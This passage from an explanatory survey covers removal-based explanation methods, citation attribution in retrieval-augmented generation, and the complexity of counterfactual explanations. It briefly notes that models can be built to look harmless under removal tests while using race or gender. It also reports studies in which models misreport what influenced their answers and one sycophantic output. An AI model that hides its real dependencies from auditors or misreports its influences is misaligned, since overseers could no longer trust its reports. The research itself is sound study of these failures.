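|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
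| Patient records (PhysioNet) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. Retraining also worked well on the other images and the tables, but it barely helped the language model that answered the exam questions. MCal didn't reduce accuracy in the researchers' tests.

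The comparison favours MCal in two ways. First, MCal uses a separate correction for each share of masked features, while the retrained model has to handle all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Second, MCal is designed to do something close to what the comparison measures, since a correction that restores the original predictions also restores the share of each class. MCal also needs raw scores, which some commercial services withhold, and it may overfit when there are many classes.

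### Whether the correction hides real dependence

MCal moves predictions on masked inputs towards the original predictions, whatever the mask covered. If the black patches hide the tumour, the target in step 3 is still "tumour". If the correction succeeded completely, masking would never change the prediction, and the model would appear to depend on none of its input.

The correction can't succeed completely, because it uses only the model's scores. If masking removes everything that distinguishes tumours from healthy scans, the scores no longer distinguish them either. The correction then minimises its penalty by giving each class its overall share of the original predictions. In effect, the corrected score estimates how likely the model was to predict "tumour" for the full scan, given its output for the masked scan, which is a reasonable way to interpret a prediction made without the evidence.

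The correction can mislead in intermediate cases. Suppose the mask removes the tumour from a second scan, and the model gives raw scores of 1.0 and 2.2. The same correction changes these to 2.5 and 2.2, so the test wrongly suggests that the tumour did not affect the diagnosis. The test would detect the dependence only if "healthy" led by more than 1.5 before the correction.

The published results don't settle whether this happens often. Sridhar and colleagues found that, after the correction on brain scans, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence when shown alone, and hiding them lowered its confidence less. They count both as improvements, but a correction that concealed the model's real dependence on its inputs could produce the same results.

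Decker and colleagues propose a more cautious correction, ReCalX. It divides all the raw scores by one positive number, which depends on the share of features replaced, and they fit that number to the correct answers instead of the model's own predictions. ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by more than 80% for all four image models and by 7% to 92% for the tabular ones. The explanations also improved. When the researchers removed the three highest-ranked features from an electricity dataset and trained new models, the loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original.

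Dividing by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order, so ReCalX can't hide a change in the most probable class or correct the brain-scan error, where the most probable class was wrong. It can improve weights and affect decisions that depend on a probability threshold. If the decision is the most probable class, every irreducible set stays the same, including those that masking created.

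A more direct check would be to train a model that relies on a known clue and see whether the corrected explanation still finds it. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier work that planted such clues to test other explanation methods. They caution that a method's performance depends on the model and the task, so success with planted clues may not carry over to the system being audited.

### Explaining an altered model

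The main objection to retraining is that it explains a different model from the one in use. Hase and colleagues raise it against methods that train a separate model only for evaluation, and Madsen and colleagues raise it against remove and retrain. Both groups respond by making the retrained model the one people use. If a bank trains its fraud model on payments with missing details and then deploys that model, the explanation applies to the model that flagged the payment.

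This is a good answer for a developer who plans ahead, but it doesn't help an auditor examining a system already in use. The auditor also has to consider deception, because developers can build models that look harmless under removal tests while using race or gender in real decisions.

Training a model on incomplete inputs may also change which evidence it relies on. A model that has learned to answer from 5% of the words may spread its reliance over more of the text and depend less on any one set of words. Hase and colleagues attribute the fall from 56 to 32 points in the yes-or-no task to the ordinary models' response to unfamiliar inputs. Such a change in the retrained models could also explain the fall, and the two figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

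An auditor who can't change the model can still run a control by removing the same amount of evidence at random and comparing the results. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* uses random deletions of equal size, and Madsen and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if masking its top words lowers the model's performance more than masking random words. The control can miss spoofing specific to one feature, such as replacing a foreign country with a reassuring home country. But it catches the failure found in ResNet-50, where removing random regions changed the prediction as often as removing the regions in the explanation.

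## Evidence that duplicates other evidence or what the model already knows

A removal test can mislead even when a model handles incomplete inputs well, because other evidence may replace what the tester removes. This often happens with language models that answer questions from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. Several passages may state the same fact, and the model may also have learned it in training.

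### Two passages with the same date

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and two of the passages in the prompt give the correct year. The table shows made-up probabilities that the model will answer with that year.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the year |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| First only | 0.94 |
| Second only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

In a leave-one-out test, each passage has an effect of only 0.01, so neither gets credit for the answer, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. The Shapley value divides this fall equally, giving each passage 0.425. If we count the model as giving the year when the probability is above 0.5, the only irreducible set contains both passages.

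*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents that contain text and charts. When a tester masks one statement of a fact, the model can still answer from a copy elsewhere. The paper also tests ContextCite, a method that removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. The copies of a fact together received about as much credit as the single relevant passage did in comparison cases, so each copy looked less important than it would have on its own.

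Redundancy can also distort the benchmarks used to judge removal methods. One way to build a benchmark is to mask each element of a page in turn, keep the element whose removal makes the model assign the lowest probability to the answer, and discard ambiguous cases. In a check of 145 questions, this procedure kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once and 37% of those whose fact had a copy. A benchmark built this way contains fewer cases where removal fails, so it may make removal methods look better than they are.

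The error causes practical problems when a system uses removal scores to shorten a prompt. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares leave-one-out scores with Shapley values while keeping the rest of the system the same. The leave-one-out scores greatly underestimated the importance of duplicated supporting sentences, and the choice of what to keep became almost random. In the bridge example, a system that dropped every passage with an effect below 0.05 would drop both, and the probability of the right answer would fall to 0.10.

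Removing duplicates before the test would avoid some of these problems, and many measures of search quality already penalise repetition. But *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) points out that a repeated fact may reinforce a correct answer by making its words more probable. This could explain the small rise from 0.94 to 0.95, which a tester would miss by deleting the duplicate first.

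### Whether a duplicate counts as a cause

Lawyers have long used a version of the leave-one-out test called the "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the injury alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination as a case in which a theory of causality recognises a cause that doesn't pass the but-for test.

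There are two reasonable ways to judge whether a passage about the bridge mattered. One is to ask whether the model would have given the same answer without it, which is the right test for someone deciding whether to keep paying for a source. The other is to ask whether the answer came from that passage, which is what a reader wants to know when checking whether a citation is honest. The model may have taken the year from the first passage, even if it would have taken the same year from the second had the first been missing.

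Evidence is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if it produces the output without the other evidence. Each passage about the bridge is sufficient but not necessary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines sufficiency more strictly, requiring that a set of feature values lead to the output whatever values the other features take. If a third passage with a different year could change the model's answer, neither original passage would be sufficient in this sense.

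One way to repair the but-for test is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the evidence in some other situation. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* counts a feature's value as an actual cause if the output depends on it in some context. Each of the two passages qualifies, because the answer depends on it once the other is removed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines a cause as a smallest set of factors whose change alters the outcome, where the tester may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. If the tester considers only the passages and the answer, the cause is the pair of passages, as with irreducible sets.

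Neither result shows which passage the model took the year from. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* discusses a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet most people would say she broke it and Billy didn't. Her throw passes the test if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because the bottle then survives if she doesn't throw. But this works only because we can observe which rock hit. For a language model, the corresponding fact lies inside the model, and a tester who sees only prompts and answers can't hold it fixed.

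### When the copy is in the model's memory

Suppose the model had learned the bridge's opening year in training and would give it with probability 0.93 even without the passages. Removing both passages would then have almost no effect, because the year is also stored in the model's weights, and the tester can't remove it from there by editing the prompt.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a software library for data analysis. One passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. The model may already know this, so the passage can score close to zero, as an irrelevant passage would. A system that discarded it would lose the evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

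To study this under controlled conditions, Trinh and colleagues trained three language models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions a context of three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. They then scored the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT (a faster way to approximate leave-one-out scores) and TracLLM (designed for long prompts).

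The rankings changed considerably once a model had learned some of the material. Agreement between the original and retrained models' rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. The scores tended to fall with the three methods that track the probability of the model's response, but changed only slightly with TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead.

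The researchers also measured the necessity and sufficiency of the highest-ranked passages. Let A be the model's accuracy on the questions with a given set of passages. Then

sufficiency = [A(top passages only) − A(none)] / [A(all) − A(none)], and

necessity = [A(all) − A(all except the top passages)] / [A(all) − A(none)].

For the original version of Qwen3 32B, the largest model, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. Those three alone raised accuracy as much as all six passages did, but removing them lost less than half of the gain because the other three contained much of the same information. Testing only necessity would have made the top passages look much less useful.

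Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way before and after the training, since a passage that contributes to the answer still does so when the model also knows its content. But the retrained model needs the passage less, so a method meant to measure dependence should give it a lower score. Their standard seems better suited to judging whether a passage supports the answer than whether the model used it.

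Another of their results is a problem on either view. They adapted the four methods to predict whether each passage contained material from the extra training, assuming that a relevant passage with a low score repeats what the model knows. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two smaller models, choosing a different cut-off for the scores didn't help either. The tester therefore can't infer from a low score whether the model already knew what the passage contained.

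### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

If a tester deletes a date, the model may find the same date elsewhere. If the tester replaces it with a false date, the passages and the model's memory disagree, and the answer shows which of them the model followed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use this idea to find out where a model's claims come from:

1. Ask a question and find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
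2. Replace the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, classify the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, classify the claim as coming from memory.

They left out cases in which the question contained the value, and counted a case as undecided if the answer contained neither value. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model took this absurd date from them and wrote that Apple had released the phone on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that no longer gave that date.

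Abbas and colleagues tested six small open models on 800 questions each. The share of citable claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, almost twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models tested, at least 89% of the claims from memory had a citation, so readers could infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had one.

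The researchers then used these results to judge other methods by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out deletion scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran on one model with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507.

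They say the results were poor because deletion doesn't force the model to choose between values. When the tester deletes a passage about the Seljuk Empire, the model can still take 1037 from another passage or from memory, so the probability of the answer hardly changes. Deleting all the passages leaves only memory, and this did somewhat better, with scores of 0.619 to 0.751.

The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact point in the answer where the date appears, and averaged 0.79. But they mainly detect what the model knew, and a model can know a fact and still take it from the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. The researchers concluded that even their own detector was too inaccurate to use for warning readers.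 On every model, fewer than half of the claims it ranked as most suspicious came from memory.

### What a false date measures

One problem with the substitution test is that its results depend on how far the tester moves the date, as these rates of answering from memory show.

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
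| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject a passage that dates the iPhone to the 1860s, and doing so doesn't show that it ignores passages with believable dates. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change is probably the best guide to where ordinary answers come from, and it gives about half the default rate for the 7B model.

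Redundant evidence also caused an error in the test itself. At first the researchers edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that read the year from the title would seem to have remembered it. People discovered the problem when they reviewed 97 of the automatic classifications and disagreed with 18, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles as well, and excluding questions that contained the value, reduced the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

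In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model repeated the false value planted in the passage but also gave the true one and flagged a problem with the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake. The smaller Qwen models together did this only once. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the largest model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. More capable models may flag such edits more often, which would make the results harder to interpret.

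A more basic objection is that substitution creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. Originally, both gave 1037 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. The test shows that the model answers from memory when the passages say 1866, but it may still have read the date from the original passages. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, criticize earlier methods that rely on conflicting text for this reason. In their view, such methods confuse the source of an answer with how a model resolves a conflict.

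### Looking for the source inside the model

Brink and colleagues avoid the conflict by building examples in which only one source is available. They take a Wikipedia passage that mentions, for example, a person, and check whether the model can name the person without the passage. If the model can, they delete every mention of the name, so it has to answer from memory. If it can't, they leave the name in, so it has to take the answer from the passage. They record the model's internal activity as it answers and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether the model is using memory or the passage.

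For three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both sources equally and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

The researchers then tried the probe on questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage, and the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. This is close to the result of the substitution test, where a model followed the passages for 191 (86.8%) of the 220 claims it could have made from memory. The studies used different data, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, both suggest that small models usually rely on the passage when they could answer from either source, even though removing the passage might not change the answer.

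A probe comes closer than a removal test to showing which source the model used. But Brink and colleagues trained it only on cases with a single source, and nobody has an independent record of which source the model used when both were available, so the 87.1% is hard to check. The probe also reacts to the words in the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 72% when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated paragraph. And it requires access to the model's internal activity and a new classifier for each model, so most users of commercial systems can't use it.

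### Asking the model what influenced it

Most users have only the model's answer, so it would help if the model could accurately report what that answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can do this. They compare the models' reports with what the models predict when evidence is removed.

The researchers ask the model a question together with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Then they ask the question four more times without that information. If the model didn't give the suggested answer the first time, they count the information as non-influential. If it did, they count the information as influential when the model repeats that answer in at most one of the four reruns, and as non-influential when it repeats it in at least three. They leave out cases where it repeats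 the answer in exactly two.

In October 2026, researchers tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They instructed each model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone. They scored these lines by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model reports and the share of non-influential ones that it correctly leaves out. A model that always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses scores 0.50.

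The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them reported the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%). GPT-5 mini reported 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the others, so its reports were hardly more informative. GPT-5.5 scored highest, reporting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

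Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to give better reports. They kept each model's own reasoning and answers and rewrote only the final line to match what the reruns had shown. On a test set of 105 questions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they trained one of the models in the same way but with randomly assigned final lines, its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from the rerun results and not from practice at writing such lines.

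Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule that reports the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influences them. It fails when the answer and the suggestion agree, because the model might have given that answer anyway. On these harder cases, training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

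In its remaining errors, the trained model often confuses agreeing with information with depending on it. In 48 of 50 examined cases where it wrongly credited the information, it would have given the same answer anyway. For example, a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses. The model gave that number in all four reruns, yet it stated in its final line that it would not have done so without the suggestion. The model also made the opposite error. After a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, it adopted the answer and reported that it had relied on nothing, although it had named Bobby Ewing in every rerun.

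### Training the reasoning instead of the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use removal results to train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They add a cue to the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and compare the model's answers with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. The training favours reasoning that leads the second model to a correct prediction.

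On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the second model identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In another dataset, a woman asked about having eaten her husband's last doughnut, which she thought was no big deal. Before the training, the model mentioned her view and then argued that the act was minor. After the training, it explained why the act was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

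This training helped much less when the cue opposed an answer, such as a comment marking one of the options as incorrect. On a combined measure of finding influence and avoiding false alarms, Qwen3 235B improved from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one. Zhou and colleagues' definition doesn't cover opposing evidence, because it counts information as influential only if the model gives the answer that the information supports.

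Improving a model's reasoning may also leave the user no better informed. Zhou and colleagues used an older method than Hase and Potts did to train a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the final line, which is what the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

### When pictures and text contain the same information

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models that take both pictures and text, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, what they would answer from each input alone. They then removed one input and compared the models' actual answers with what they had predicted. Because there are only two inputs, removing the picture tests both whether the picture is necessary and whether the text is sufficient.

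Two of the four tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture, so either should have been enough. For problems about whether a function is odd or even, the models' reports implied that either version was enough in 92.6% of cases, but this was true in 80.9%. For problems about the maximum flow through a network, the figures were 88.3% and 54.6%. A tester therefore can't identify evidence that is redundant for a model just by checking that two inputs contain the same information, even if they are equivalent for a person who can read both.

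The models were worse at predicting the effect of evidence they hadn't seen. When they named a film's genres from only its plot summary or only its poster, they typically predicted that the other input would change their answer in 9.6% of cases, but it did so in 70.1%. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two.

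Some of this gap comes from the wording of the prompts, which told the models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two of the models, the typical prediction for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still too low in most cases. Asking for a report also changed some answers, but the gap remained when both sides of the comparison used the same prompt format.

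One result is more favourable to self-reports. Javadov and colleagues used 55 questions about driving scenes for which an earlier dataset recorded which camera view contained the answer, and split the six views into two groups. When a model's report singled out one group, that group contained the answer 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the researchers inferred the group from the removal results. When a model gave the same answer with either group alone, removal couldn't single out a group. Models may therefore be able to identify the relevant evidence even when removal can't, but this doesn't show that they used it.

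### When "none" would be the wrong report

Zhou and colleagues count redundant information as non-influential, though they note that a model may still have used it internally. This rule is sensible for a user's suggestion. If the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, its agreement is a separate reason to believe the answer, and reporting the suggestion as an influence would hide this.

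The rule works badly for the two passages about the bridge. When the tester removes one, the model can still use the other and gives the correct year with probability 0.94, so there is a 98% chance that at least three of the four reruns will give that year. Both passages then count as non-influential, and the correct final line under the rule is "none". But the instructions reserve "none" for answers from the model's own knowledge, and this model would give the year only 10% of the time with both passages removed. A reader who trusted the report would see no reason to check the passages, even if both had copied the year from the same unreliable website.

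Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with a single piece of information and prompts whose pieces supported conflicting answers, so their results don't show what the trained models would report when two pieces agree. They note that detecting pieces that matter only together would require rerunning the model without combinations of them. In the bridge example, four reruns with both passages removed would probably show that the prediction depends on them, and the model could learn to report that either passage would have been enough. But a prompt with ten passages has 1,013 groups of two or more, and the tester may not know in advance which passages can replace each other.

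## How hard it is to compute which evidence mattered

A set of n pieces of evidence has 2ⁿ subsets, so each additional piece doubles the number. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets. For a Facebook user who has liked 216 pages, the number is about 10⁶⁵. Even a tester who knew that hiding seven pages would reverse a prediction would have about 3.9 trillion sets of seven to try, which would take 46 days at a million predictions per second.

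A linear model makes this search unnecessary. Its score is a weighted sum, so removing feature i always lowers the score by

βᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its actual value and bᵢ its replacement value. This effect is the same whatever else the tester has removed. The tester can therefore sort the 216 effects once and remove pages from the top of the list until the decision changes, which, by Martens and Provost's proof, gives a smallest set.

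### How interactions break the shortcut

Suppose a model flags a guest list if it includes any two people who are not friends, and the model's score is the number of such pairs. Chris is not friends with Ann, Bob or Dana. The only other pairs who are not friends are Ann and Ed, Bob and Fay, and Dana and Gus, so the score is 6.

Removing Ann, Bob and Dana lifts the flag. But a search that always removes the person whose removal lowers the score most will start with Chris, who is in three of the pairs. Three separate pairs then remain, and the search has to remove one person from each, making four in all. If it removes Ed, Fay and Gus, the result is irreducible, so testing its subsets won't shorten it. Sorting fails here because the effect of removing one person depends on who else has been removed. Removing Ann, for example, lowers the score by 2 if Chris is still there and by 1 if he is not.

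Removing the fewest guests is the same as keeping the largest group in which everyone is friends. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The post notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. A small neural network can implement the guest-list model, with one hidden unit for each pair of people who are not friends. A program that could quickly find the smallest reversing set for any neural network could therefore quickly find the 300 friends too.

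### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For 216 features, n³ is about 10 million. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, compare NP problems to a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

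A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including deciding whether a social network contains a group of a given size whose members are all friends with each other. No one has found an efficient algorithm for any of them despite decades of work.

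Such results rule out an efficient algorithm only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question on December 3, 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) then said in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P differs from NP. Basu and Sabin report that he soon came to feel a proof was not far off. Computational Complexity, however, advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Even a proof that P equals NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

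NP-hard problems also don't necessarily take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, would have implied that many of them do, but Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it. An algorithm can still be much too slow even if it is faster than exponential.

### Removing evidence, changing it, and keeping it realistic

With fixed replacement values, each feature is either kept or replaced, and one run of the model can check whether removing a given set of features reverses the decision. The guest-list example shows that finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard for neural networks.

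A single pass through the features can fail to find an irreducible set, because removing more evidence sometimes undoes the effect of removing less. In such a pass, the tester removes every feature, then goes through them once and puts back each one that doesn't restore the original decision. Suppose a system acts only when A1, A2 and A3 are all present, when only A1 is present, or when only A2 is present. Removing all three features stops it. Putting back A1 alone or A2 alone makes it act again, so both stay out. Putting back A3 doesn't, so the procedure ends with {A1, A2} removed. That set isn't irreducible, because removing A1 alone would also have stopped the system.

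Other counterfactual methods let the chosen features take any value. The procedure then always works, because if changing some features can flip a decision, allowing more features to change can still flip it, since the extra ones can keep their original values. But each check is harder, because the tester has to find out whether any combination of new values would flip the decision.

Finding the fewest features that would have to change to alter a decision is easy for a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives a decision, so the tester can look at every leaf with a different decision, count the features that would have to change for the case to reach it, and choose the leaf with the lowest count. A neural network has no short list of outcomes to check, and the problem is NP-complete.

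A tester may also want to exclude unrealistic inputs, such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) represents this by pairing the model with a detector that classifies inputs as realistic or not. Its example is a decision tree that distinguishes pictures of the digits 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm can find an irreducible set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" whatever the other pixels are. But that guarantee has to cover unrealistic pictures too, such as a cat that the tree might otherwise classify as a 1. If the tester considers only pictures of a 0 or a 1, and needs a neural network to recognise them, the task becomes NP-hard.

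Amir and colleagues prove that, in general, explaining a model together with a detector that identifies realistic inputs is about as hard as explaining the detector. Restricting a test to realistic inputs can therefore remove the computational advantage of a simple model.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results of this kind, some of which are in the table. Decision diagrams are a more general form of decision trees. In the results for realistic changes, the detector can be a neural network.

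| Model | Smallest change that flips the decision | Smallest realistic change that flips it | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Efficient | NP-complete | Efficient |
| Decision diagram | Efficient | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The smallest change that alters the prediction is easy to find for one linear classifier but NP-complete to find for an ensemble of them. The difficulty can also depend on how distance is measured. For classifiers that compare a case with its nearest neighbours, an efficient algorithm can find the closest change if the features are continuous and distance is measured in a straight line, but the problem is NP-complete if distance is the sum of the changes in all features.

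### Why sufficient sets are harder

The last column of the table covers sets of features that guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. In a decision tree, such a set has to rule out every leaf with a different decision. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Artelt and colleagues list trees as an easy case, but the result they cite seems to concern irreducible sets rather than the smallest ones.

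For a neural network, even checking a proposed set of features is hard, because a single overlooked combination of the other features could change the decision. The class Σ₂ᵖ includes problems that ask whether there is a set for which every combination of the remaining features leaves the decision unchanged. Most researchers believe the hardest problems in this class are harder than NP-complete ones.

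The difficulty again depends on what replaces the other features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (*Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, 2025) prove that if the other features take fixed replacement values, finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is only NP-complete. If the tester draws those values at random and requires the decision to stay the same with a certain probability, the problem is again harder than NP-complete, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

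Random draws also make decision trees harder to explain. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that, with a probability requirement, finding even an irreducible set for a single prediction is NP-hard for a tree. The paper's results are more encouraging for sets of features that matter on average over a whole dataset. An efficient algorithm can find an irreducible set of this kind for any model, including a neural network, and can come within a constant factor of the smallest set. That may help a developer understand a model, but it doesn't give a refused applicant an explanation of one decision.

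### How close an efficient method can get

An algorithm that came close to the smallest set would be good enough for most purposes. Artelt and colleagues study approximation for the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which is the sum of a penalty for changing the input and the squared distance between the model's output and the desired output. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible value, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for models with yes-or-no inputs, including neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

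For neural networks, the proof works as follows:

1. Take a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each with three alternatives, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Deciding whether some assignment of values meets every condition is a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT.
2. Build a network that outputs 0 if its input represents an assignment that meets every condition, and at least some huge number M otherwise.
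3. Ask for a counterfactual with the output 0. If a suitable assignment exists, the best value of the objective is no more than the highest possible cost of changing the input. Every input that fails a condition has a value of at least M².
4. Make M so large that M² exceeds 2^p(n) times that highest cost. The approximation algorithm must then return a suitable assignment whenever there is one, so it solves 3-SAT.

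The factor is so large because finding even one input that produces the desired output is hard. An evidence test of a non-default decision usually avoids this difficulty, since removing everything reverses the decision. The theorem therefore doesn't show that short evidence sets are hard to approximate.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves a more relevant theorem. With fixed replacement values, finding a sufficient set for a neural network is NP-hard even if the set only has to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is now the number of features and ε is any positive number. If there are only two possible decisions, the theorem also covers evidence sets. When every feature starts at its replacement value, the smallest set that preserves the resulting decision as all the other features return to their actual values is also the smallest set whose removal reverses the original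 decision. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 4,000. Simply choosing all 10,000 features is already within a factor of 10,000, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee a much better answer than that.

### Guarantees for small models

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, accept that some steps may be slow and aim for a stronger guarantee. Their example, translated into a loan decision, is a lender that approves anyone who has both a job and savings, or who has a guarantor. The applicant has a job but no savings or guarantor. An ordinary counterfactual shows that the applicant would get the loan with savings. Their explanation also shows that the applicant must keep the job, and that with a job and savings, having a guarantor makes no difference. This partly answers Barocas and colleagues' complaint that explanations don't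 mention which features have to stay the same.

The method uses a solver, a program that either finds an input with specified properties or proves that none exists. The method goes through the features once, holding each at its actual value if the solver finds that changing the others can still flip the decision. This leaves an irreducible set of changes and an altered case. The method then goes through the unchanged features and releases each one if the solver proves that its value doesn't affect the new decision. The number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the number of features, but the time each call takes has no such limit.

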